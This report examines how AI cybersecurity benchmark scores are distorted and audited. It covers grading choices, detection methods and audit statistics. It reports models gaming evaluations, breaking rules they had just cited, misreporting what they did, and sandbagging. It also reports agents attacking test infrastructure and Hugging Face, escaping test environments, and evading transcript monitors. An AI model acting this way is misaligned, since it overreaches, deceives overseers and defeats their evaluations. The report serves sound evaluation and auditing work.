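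One argument for everyone using the same harness is that it would prevent faults like the early stop sequence and the rejected token limit, and make denominators consistent. There is also good evidence that its grader can be reliable. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to read and grade the answers, and its grades matched those of a second model, Sonnet 4.6, 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 also graded 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases correctly.

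A common grader would not be enough, because much of the distortion in the rankings arises before grading. On AthenaBench, changing only the prompts and inference settings reordered the models heavily (a rank correlation of 0.34), while changing only the grader left the order almost intact (0.99). A full harness also standardizes the prompts and inference settings, but its choices may suit some models better than others. Primus-Nemotron fell from 87% to 76% on MMLU-CS under the standard harness, and the audit doesn't isolate which of the changes caused the drop.

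Some scoring choices also have no single right answer. In CTI-Bench's attribution task, the model reads a report with the attacker's name removed and names the group responsible. For one report, Llama-3.3 answered Transparent Tribe when the reference was SideCopy, a related group. Llama-3.3 got 22 of 50 reports right (44%) under strict marking and 35 (70%) when related groups were also accepted. An analyst looking for a first lead may find a related group useful, but one who has to name the culprit in public would count it as an error.

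Scores on multiple-choice questions can also depend on how testers extract the answer. They can have the model write an answer, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with written answers and 86.6% with probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%, respectively. Scoring by probabilities avoids formatting problems, but a security team normally uses what the model writes.

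Whether to penalize formatting errors depends on the purpose of the score. Berriche and colleagues ignored superficial ones because none of the eight benchmarks sets out to test formatting, which is sensible for measuring knowledge. But if a company passes the model's answers straight to another program, an unreadable answer is a failure, and a strict extraction rule gives a score closer to the success rate the company will see.

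CyberGym's stricter rule is debatable too. In 110 of its tasks, the description and the patch point to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report, so a model could do as instructed and still miss the intended flaw. Ding and Wu want benchmarks to state whether they require the intended flaw or accept any real one. For a government assessing risk, an input that triggers any real flaw is evidence of a dangerous ability, but a defender confirming a particular bug report needs an input that triggers that bug.

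Testers can publish the score under each defensible rule. If they have kept the raw outputs, it takes little work to compare extraction rules, partial credit and denominators, because they can re-score those outputs without running the tested model again. They need new runs to compare prompt modes or token limits.

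## Passes obtained by cheating or by remembering the answer

A grader checks whether a model reached the required result, but usually not how. If a model copies the flag from a solution posted online, the grader accepts it like any other correct flag. Testers therefore need both a pass rate, which is the share of attempts that the grader accepts, and a solve rate, which is the share of attempts that the grader accepts and in which the model did not cheat.

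### What counts as cheating

AISI's definition of cheating includes both going outside a task's scope and breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI does not use the label to imply that the model intended to deceive anyone. Under CAISI's definition, given by Hamin and Edelman in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. A model can do that without breaking any stated rule.

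Models get unearned passes in four main ways:

- They look up a published solution. CAISI found agents reading walkthroughs that competitors had posted after a capture-the-flag contest.
- They exploit the grader by producing the result it checks for without doing the task. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, several models knocked a server offline by overloading it, when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability.
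- They act outside the task's scope, for example by attacking the computer that runs the test.
- They recall the answer from training, because the task or its solution was in the text they learned from.

CAISI points out that a model can look up the solution to a task written after its training ended. Using recent tasks therefore protects against remembered answers but not against answers the model looks up.

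Some cases are hard to classify. A human expert would normally search for a general technique, such as how a type of encryption can fail. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) allows such searches but counts searching for the solution to the particular challenge as cheating, even if the search finds nothing. It also counts reading the flag on the model's own machine as cheating, but allows reading it on the target system. CAISI lists guessing the flag among the unsuccessful ways of cheating, while *Every Model Cheats* does not count made-up flags as cheating. Every model in CAISI's Cybench records tried guessing on at least one task.

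A model may remember an upstream fix (the repair that a project's own developers have already published) from training and reproduce it without looking anything up. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, accepts that human developers also rely on things they have seen before, but counts recall as cheating because the test's prompt required solutions based on the model's own reasoning. Recall fits AISI's definition of cheating poorly, because a model can hardly choose not to remember. A recalled fix is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new vulnerability, though this doesn't matter to a company that only wants a known flaw repaired.

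### The Dreadnode study

Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode, an American AI security company, ran 22 models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty tasks in Cybench, and published the results in July 2026. The agents had web search, and each attempt could last up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts, which produced 1,518 transcripts.

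The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and forbade searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The researchers excluded one model's 23 attempts under the standard prompt because the model had stopped almost at once.

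| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes with cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Share of attempts with cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

The researchers reviewed every transcript in four stages. First, a language model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the whole transcript and compared each action with a list of what counted as cheating. A simple program then searched for suspicious patterns. The researchers designed it to flag too much because the judge tended to miss brief signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. The judge then looked again, in context, at any action that only the program had flagged. Finally, a person settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the less certain verdicts.

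If both the judge and the program missed an instance of cheating, the process accepted the transcript as clean. The researchers did not measure the judge's accuracy independently. The judge was also one of the 22 models under test and had the second-lowest cheating rate. The study doesn't rule out that the judge was lenient towards itself, though the low rate may be a coincidence.

Kouremetis and colleagues say the pass rates were inflated by up to five times. They cite GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks at baseline, only two of them without cheating. But under the standard prompt, it passed 11, nine of them without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline, eight of them without cheating, and 20 under the standard prompt, all without cheating. For both models, the baseline pass rate was a better guide than the baseline solve rate to what they could do under clear rules, because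 the solve rate excludes tasks the model cheated on but could have solved honestly.

On other tasks, cheating did take the place of ability. Every baseline pass on five of the tasks involved cheating, and these tasks account for 40 of the 78 cheated passes. Under the stricter prompts, models solved two of the five a total of 14 times without cheating. Models passed the other three 20 times at baseline, but solved them without cheating only once in 129 attempts under the stricter prompts.

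Even with the severe prompt, eight models had at least one cheated pass. The prompt cut attempts involving web search from 161 to 25, but attempts that involved searching the test's own systems rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Kouremetis (2026), in a blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, writes that the prompts increased cheating in four models, but the full paper attributes the small increases it found to chance. With one attempt per task, two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23.

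### Why other estimates are lower

Earlier estimates of cheating on Cybench were much lower. CAISI found that cheating had produced the solution in 0.3% of its transcripts. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful transcripts (3.4%) in April 2026.

AISI detected attempted cheating by all five models it tested on its own security tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 rate is 67 of 475 runs, a total that would match five attempts at each of the 95 narrow tasks.

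The studies divide different counts by different totals. The Dreadnode results can be recalculated to match each of them.

| Measure | Other study | Dreadnode baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with cheating, out of all attempts | 0.3% (CAISI) | 15.4% |
| Passes with cheating, out of all passes | 3.4% (Meerkat) | 37.1% |
| Attempts with any cheating, out of all attempts | 7.8% to 14.1% (AISI) | 33.0% |

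Using the same denominator narrows the gap with CAISI, but Dreadnode's rates are still about 2 to 50 times as high as the others. Internet access explains part of this. Dreadnode gave its agents dedicated search tools, and 96% of the baseline attempts with cheating involved the web. CAISI's agents could reach the internet only by writing commands or code. AISI's agents could also search online, but fewer solutions to AISI's own tasks should be available there.

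The models also differed between CAISI and Dreadnode. CAISI searched old records and caught only GPT-5, in three instances, and o3, in one, using online solutions. Most of Dreadnode's models were newer and better at using tools.

A missing rule can't explain the gap with CAISI, whose prompt also didn't forbid looking up walkthroughs. It may explain some of the gap with AISI, which sets rules for each task. For the three models in both studies, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Dreadnode found cheating in 22% to 57% of attempts at baseline and 9% to 30% under the standard prompt, while AISI found it in 9% to 14%.

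The detection methods err in different directions. CAISI counted only cases in which cheating had led to the solution and a person had confirmed this, and it calls its figure a lower bound. AISI adjusted its automated monitor to reduce false alarms and warns that the monitor may have missed some cases. Dreadnode counted any pass that contained a forbidden search, whether or not the search helped, so cheating may not have contributed to some of its 78 cheated passes.

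Cheating rates also vary between benchmarks run by the same laboratory. CAISI found successful cheating in 4.8% of its CVE-Bench transcripts, 16 times the rate on Cybench. A few tasks had loopholes that several models discovered, so a cheating rate partly measures how many loopholes the test designers left.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they reported the action accurately but called it permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

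The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 had no written reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, because it sets how much it writes before each step. AISI also saw models write about whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

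A model's explanation can also be misleading. In one of Compagna's cases, an agent searching its own workspace found a finished version of the code it was supposed to write. It copied the code character for character, then wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had worked out independently. The transcript contained no earlier draft or idea for a solution.

### How to count a cheated attempt

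When testers find a cheated attempt, they can count it as a failure, exclude it or count it as a success. In June, METR (2026) tried all three when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheated attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
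| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When METR excluded the cheated attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's ability. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

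The same choice affects a plain success rate. In Dreadnode's baseline results, counting cheated passes as failures gives 26.1%, and counting them as successes gives 41.5%. Leaving out all 167 attempts with any cheating gives 38.9%. This last figure is probably too high for the whole suite, because the models cheated most often on the tasks they found hardest. Publishing the number of clean passes, cheated passes and cheated failures would let readers calculate all three rates.

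### Cheating rates in the newest models

The newest models seem to cheat less, although most of the evidence comes from outside security. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,810 passing transcripts at the data company Scale AI. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had deliberately exploited the test in 24% of the tasks it passed. That share rose to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero in 96 tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

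A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the calculation. This explains little of the fall in the cheating rate between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because on the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate was 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues treat the comparisons between models as descriptive because they did not hold internet access and other settings constant.

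Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

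GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. These rates can't be used to correct a pass rate on security tasks, because the tasks are different and the test counts harmful shortcuts that would never help a model find a flag. But they suggest that Dreadnode's average of 33% may be too high for the latest models from some developers and too low for others.

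A low measured rate of cheating could also mean that cheating has become harder to detect. METR wrote in June that it could become more concerned if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to evade monitoring. Luo and colleagues examined what the models did as well as what they wrote, which makes cheating harder to hide, but their method could still miss a new kind of shortcut.

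### Answers remembered from training

An agent that remembers a fix leaves no forbidden search or file access in the transcript, so reviewers have to infer recall from the answer. The security company Endor Labs runs a benchmark that gives coding agents real projects and checks whether their solutions work and are secure. Compagna searched the agents' code from this benchmark for details the agents could hardly have invented, such as long comments copied word for word from the upstream fix, spelling mistakes from that fix, or the catalogue number of a vulnerability that was not in the prompt. Recall accounted for 137 of the 182 confirmed cases of cheating.

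Correcting for cheating lowered the share of working solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 80.7% to 73.7%. The share that passed the security tests fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, although part of that drop came from a repair to the scoring. The correction catches only close copying, so if a model remembered the idea of a fix but wrote different code, its solution would be counted as original.

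Researchers can deliberately induce recall to see how it affects a score. *RustMizan* (2026) reports that training several open models on the benchmark's own questions about vulnerabilities in the programming language Rust raised their detection scores. Altering the code in ways that did not affect the flaw then reduced the inflation in the score for locating the faulty lines by up to 71.2 points. But some of the trained models still did very well at saying whether code was vulnerable, so altering the code did not remove the whole advantage.

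Ten rounds of training on the exact questions is an extreme case. Ordinary training data may include a vulnerability without including the answer to a test question about it. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) examines models whose training data and test shared some CVE numbers, the public identifiers of known vulnerabilities. It reports no consistent advantage on those vulnerabilities. For the overlaps that the researchers verified, the training data did not contain the particular piece of faulty code in the test.

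Testers can also compare a model's results on vulnerabilities published before and after its training data ends. If the model relied heavily on recall, it should do much worse on the later ones. *BenchChecker* (2026) notes that this effect was limited in recent security benchmarks, both for finding and patching vulnerabilities and for demonstrating that they are real.

These results are compatible with Compagna's, because a model can obviously copy a fix from memory that it could also have worked out, and such copying makes little difference to the success rate. The effect of remembering a fix probably also depends on the task, since a published fix directly answers a patching task but only partly helps with an attack.

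### Remedies and their limits

Telling the model the rules takes almost no effort, and Dreadnode's results suggest that it helps. But the rules have to match what the testers consider acceptable. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) describes an old prompt that forbade looking up any further details of a vulnerability, even though the testers thought it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code. A model that strictly obeyed the prompt would have been at a disadvantage compared with one that ignored it.

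Testers can prevent most searches for solutions by blocking internet access. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. Its security tests still let agents install software and visit approved sites, because agents also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. When the test is meant to estimate risk, a complete ban could make the success rate too low, since a real attacker would have internet access.

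A closed network doesn't stop a model from finding an answer that is already inside it. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that the testers had left within reach. The network must also be secure against the model under test. In one AISI test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the solution to a benchmark.

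Unpublished tasks protect against looking up or recalling the answer, at least until the tasks leak. But they make results harder for outsiders to check, and they don't stop a model from exploiting the grader or leaving the task's scope. AISI found attempted cheating on its own tasks. Testers who use public tasks can alter them. *PatchBench* (2026) proposes moving known vulnerabilities into different code and changing the code around them, so that a memorised patch no longer fits. Testers would have to keep doing this as new models train on the old versions.

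Reviewing transcripts can reveal cheating that these measures failed to prevent. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the agency automated this review. Three language models each read the transcript with a list of known ways to cheat, the grader's verdict and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and the tool reports the case if the average is at least 5. Including the intended solution made the reviews much more reliable, since flags can be hidden in many places and an unusual way of finding one isn't necessarily cheating.

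People don't always agree on these verdicts either. Two researchers at Scale AI independently sorted 39 transcripts into legitimate passes, deliberate exploitation and other unearned passes, and they agreed on 31. Their automated judges gave the same verdicts on all 31, but those were the clearer cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a shortcut in each task so that software can record whenever a model takes it, which avoids relying on such judgments. This reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but may miss any others that the model finds.

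Closing a loophole may take more than one try. When Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks, they found that blocking the route a model had used could leave the same solution reachable by another route. They now repeat the original exploit against each repair, run new attempts and review the new passes in the same way. No attempt against the final repairs reached the protected solutions, and reviewers judged every new pass legitimate.

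## What an audit of a success rate has to check

Researchers found most of the cheating, broken tasks and grading errors described so far because they had access to the outputs or transcripts. A government or security team that reads a published success rate usually has only the percentage, so it has to rely on someone else to check the number.

In an audit, someone other than the party that stated a success rate checks the rate and the evidence for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification (confirming whether a particular claim is true) from evaluation (measuring the properties of a system or a company). It calls for auditors to do both, and to examine a company's security and decision-making as well as its models. Auditing one success rate is a much smaller job and is mostly verification.

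A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it can be run badly. A red-team exercise doesn't give a success rate, because people try to make a system fail and count a single failure as a finding however many tries it took. A company's own report contains the claim that an audit has to check.

Companies also invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI describes some of this work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. This produces a second measurement, but if it differs from the company's, readers don't know why, because nobody has checked the evidence for the first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says third-party assessments can be used to confirm a developer's evaluations, which is closer to an audit.

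### Making the claim checkable

Suppose a company says that model M solves 95% of tasks of type T. This could mean that 95% of attempts succeed, or that the model solves 95% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 26% of its attempts at each task would satisfy the second reading. The company has to add several details before an auditor can test the claim.

| Detail | Example | What readers can't tell without it |
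|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, scaffold, tools, 10 million tokens, safeguards off | Whether they would get the same performance |
| Task set | 200 tasks drawn at random from a list of 1,000 | Which other tasks the rate applies to |
| Number of attempts | Five per task, 1,000 in total | How much of the result could be luck |
| Denominator | Every attempt started, including refusals and outages | Whether the testers dropped awkward attempts |
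| Grader | Flag comparison, with cheated passes counted as failures | Whether the model earned its passes |
| Date | 1 to 5 November 2026 | Whether the tested version is still in use |

The claim is now that 950 of 1,000 attempts succeeded under these conditions, and an auditor can look for evidence against it.

### From the documentation to new tasks

The easiest step is to compare the documentation with the code and settings files, which exposes missing or contradictory settings. Berriche and colleagues found such problems with 44 of the 72 settings they looked up. This comparison can't show whether the testers did what they wrote down. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly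 state which setting to use.

Next, the auditor can re-score the stored outputs and recount the attempts. This catches misread answers, wrong denominators and errors such as outages recorded as refusals, but not runs that the company left out. If a company ran the whole suite five times and published the best result, re-scoring that run would confirm the published figure. When the success rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across runs, the best of five is about 2.3 points too high on average.

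Good records make such selection easier to spot. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run and keeping the logs of any model that acted as grader. An auditor could compare the number of logs with the company's computing or billing records to see whether any logs are missing.

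The third step is to review a sample of transcripts, some chosen at random and others because they are likely to contain faults. For the second group, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading attempts that ran out of tokens, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases in which a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The auditor should count faults in the random group separately, because only that group can be used to estimate how common a fault is.

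A small random sample can easily miss rare cheating. At the rate CAISI found on CVE-Bench (4.8%), a random sample of 50 transcripts would have a 91% chance of including at least one case. At the Cybench rate (0.3%), the chance would be only 14%. Raising it to 95% would take about 1,000 transcripts, which is why CAISI recommends using language models to help read them.

Simple keyword searches are an unreliable way to find refusals. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench and found that the model had refused to carry out some key steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few of these refusals but missed others that the model had phrased differently.

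Transcripts can also show that a score is too low because the tasks are faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark. Leaving those tasks out raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Transcript review can also miss cases where a model recalled an answer instead of working it out.

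In the fourth step, the auditor re-runs a random sample of the company's tasks in the stated configuration. A much lower rate could mean that the published figure came from a lucky run, an undisclosed setting or a different version of the model. But a re-run repeats any fault in the tasks or the grader, so a matching rate doesn't show that the model actually solved the tasks it was marked as passing.

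The auditor's own set-up can also be faulty. A provider may serve a degraded version of the model, for example one with less precise weights (the numbers learned in training) or a shorter limit on how much text it can process. The International Network therefore recommends comparing early results with the developer's scores and investigating large differences. This is a sensible way to find faults, but if the auditor keeps adjusting the set-up until the scores match, the audit is no longer an independent check.

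Using separate tasks for tuning and for measurement prevents the tuning from inflating the measured success rate. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. With 200 tasks, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the measurement. An auditor checking an existing set-up needs less tuning and can reserve more tasks for measurement.

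The last step is to test the model on tasks that the developer has not seen. A lower success rate on these tasks can be a sign that answers to the original tasks leaked or that the developer refined its prompts on those tasks. It might also mean that the new tasks are harder, so the auditor should run other models on both sets. If only the audited model does much worse on the new tasks, its original rate was probably inflated. If every model does worse, the new tasks may be harder, or all the models may have learned the old ones. Comparing how long human experts need for each set would help the auditor distinguish between these explanations.

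### How many attempts a re-run needs

Suppose the auditor wants to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%. If the true rate were below 95%, the chance of 59 successes in 59 independent attempts would be less than 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 58 attempts the figure is 5.1%, which is slightly too high. If the auditor allows one failure, the requirement rises to 92 successes in 93, because

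0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 = 0.04998

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. The test is one-sided because the auditor only wants to know whether the rate is too low. Its results therefore differ slightly from those of the Wilson interval.

| Failures allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 97% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 99% |
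|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 37% | 96% |

Failing the test doesn't show that the company's claim is false. A model with a true success rate of exactly 95%, which is high enough to make the claim correct, would fail any version of the test about 19 times in 20. Even a model with a true rate of 97% would fail the 59-attempt version five times in six.

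Refuting a claim can take far fewer attempts than confirming it. A model with a true success rate of 95% would fail four or more of 20 attempts only 1.6% of the time, so a result that bad is strong evidence against the claim. The auditor should announce in advance which results would confirm the claim, refute it or leave it unresolved.

The auditor also has to fix the number of attempts in advance. Suppose an auditor plans 59 attempts but extends the test to 93 after seeing one failure. A model with a true success rate just below 95% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. A longer test planned from the start needn't be expensive. At $10 an attempt, about what AISI paid on average at its limit of 50 million tokens, 181 attempts would cost $1,810.

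These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that they represent the tasks in the claim. Fifty-nine successes at one task show that the model can do that task reliably, but it might fail every other task of type T. Sixty successes, ten at each of six tasks, are not much better evidence. If the model either always or never solves a given task, they amount to only six independent results. A model that could solve 61% of tasks of this type would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six.

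To check a claim about a type of task, the auditor should draw 59 different tasks at random and try each one once. In NIST's terms, the company's claim is about generalized accuracy, so the sample has to represent the wider population of tasks. If the auditor makes repeated attempts at many tasks, they can use the statistical model NIST recommends to decide whether to use the remaining budget on more tasks or on more attempts at the same ones.

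Random sampling also requires a list to sample from, and nobody has a list of all the web applications that a security team might want to test. An audit can therefore confirm a success rate only for a defined collection of tasks. Applying that rate to a particular company's software requires a further argument.

### Why anyone should trust the audited rate

If an auditor reports that the 95% figure holds, readers still have to assume that the auditor was independent, had enough access, tested the version in use and could detect inflated or suppressed performance.

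Independence is doubtful when the auditor relies on the company for money or access to its models. Huo (2026) reports questions about the field's independence and science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry.

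Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which faces this problem itself. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. It tested a Google model in 2026 and says it took no compensation. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Either would reduce the financial pressure, though a company could still refuse access next time. When the auditor can release the outputs, outsiders can repeat the count and rely less on the auditor's word.

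Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz points to research models that escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed these incidents, but outsiders could not discover or verify them independently.

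The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Re-scoring requires the stored outputs, and a re-run requires the same model version, scaffold and safeguard settings, but neither requires the model's weights. Ruling out deliberate deception by the company requires much more access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to a highest level where the auditor could rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

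Some companies have begun to give outside assessors more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged. The assessors are studying alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so their presence doesn't by itself verify a success rate on security tasks.

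Even a sound audit may describe a model that customers no longer use. Companies change models, filters and surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change. An auditor could also repeat a small test on a schedule. A test of 20 attempts that raises an alarm at four or more failures would detect a fall in the success rate from 95% to 80% about 59% of the time. It would miss most smaller declines, so the company should also have to announce changes to the system.

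The hardest assumption to defend is that the auditor can tell when the measured performance isn't genuine. Cheating and remembered answers inflate a rate, and the steps above catch only some cases. A model may also underperform on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid being penalised for doing too well.

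A low success rate is harder to trust when the model may have recognised that it was being tested. In October 2026, Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned being tested much more often, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement. That assessment concerned behaviour rather than success rates, but the same doubt applies. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Apollo carries out such assessments, so it has an interest in evaluators getting that access.

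Deliberate failure matters less when the claim is that a model succeeds at least 95% of the time, because it can only lower the measured rate. A defender can therefore give weight to a high rate if the auditor has dealt with cheating and leaked answers, which let a model pass without the ability being tested. A government can't treat a low rate as proof that a model is harmless, because the model may have failed on purpose.

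### Open and secret tasks

Testing for leaked answers requires secret tasks, which outsiders can't check. But publishing tasks can measurably inflate scores. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* describes how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of those benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

Some companies keep their test tasks private. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds simulated attack campaigns from real incidents, but Irregular doesn't release the scenarios, so outsiders can judge the method but can't check for impossible tasks or faulty graders. Berriche and colleagues found wrong reference answers, and Kirgis and colleagues found flawed tasks, because they could read the material they were checking. Similar errors in a private suite could go unnoticed for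 years.

A compromise is to publish part of the suite and hold the rest back. If the testers split the tasks at random, a much higher success rate on the published part suggests a leak. With 100 tasks in each part and one attempt per task, success rates of 95% on the published part and 80% on the secret part would differ by more than three standard errors. But the secret part may not stay secret, because an evaluator who uses the company's ordinary service sends the company every prompt in readable form.

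Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests need protection. One option is for an independent custodian to hold the tasks and run the evaluation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government program that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text. If a custodian runs the evaluation, the public has to trust its tasks and grading, so someone should audit the custodian too.

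AVERI tried a technical solution in August 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google loaded the encrypted model and AVERI loaded the encrypted prompts into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. The setup hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI, which graded the answers itself.

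The pilot showed that such a test is possible, but AVERI still had to trust Google on some points. According to MINT Research, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. The prompts tested for harmful content, and the model fitted on a single chip. A test of a security agent would also need tools and a network to attack, so the two sides would have much more code to approve. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. AVERI and Google published no score, so outsiders can confirm only the design.

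Shared transcripts let outsiders check how testers obtained a result. With published logs, SWE-bench users could measure the effect of a loophole discovered later. But a transcript of a successful attempt contains the solution, so the task can't be reused once the transcript is published. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for only a representative subset of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues favour giving independent evaluators controlled access, which also suits security tasks whose transcripts contain working attacks.

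When testers can share neither tasks nor transcripts, CAISI advises them to disclose their configurations and how they reviewed the transcripts for cheating. This gives away very little, but readers have to trust that the disclosure is accurate.

An audit would cover most of these weaknesses if it combined a random open portion of the tasks with its transcripts, a secret portion held by a custodian, and full disclosure of settings. The custodian could replace secret tasks after a few uses and publish the old ones, letting outsiders eventually check their quality. MLCommons, which supplied the prompts for AVERI's test, already keeps reserve sets so that it can rotate them. The drawback is that new security tasks can take months to write, as AISI's Zero Energy did.

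### Reporting standards

NIST AI 800-2, the main American guidance on running these tests, appeared as a draft in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary and apply to automated benchmarks, including those for agents. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University urges NIST to consider research on whether agents perform reliably.

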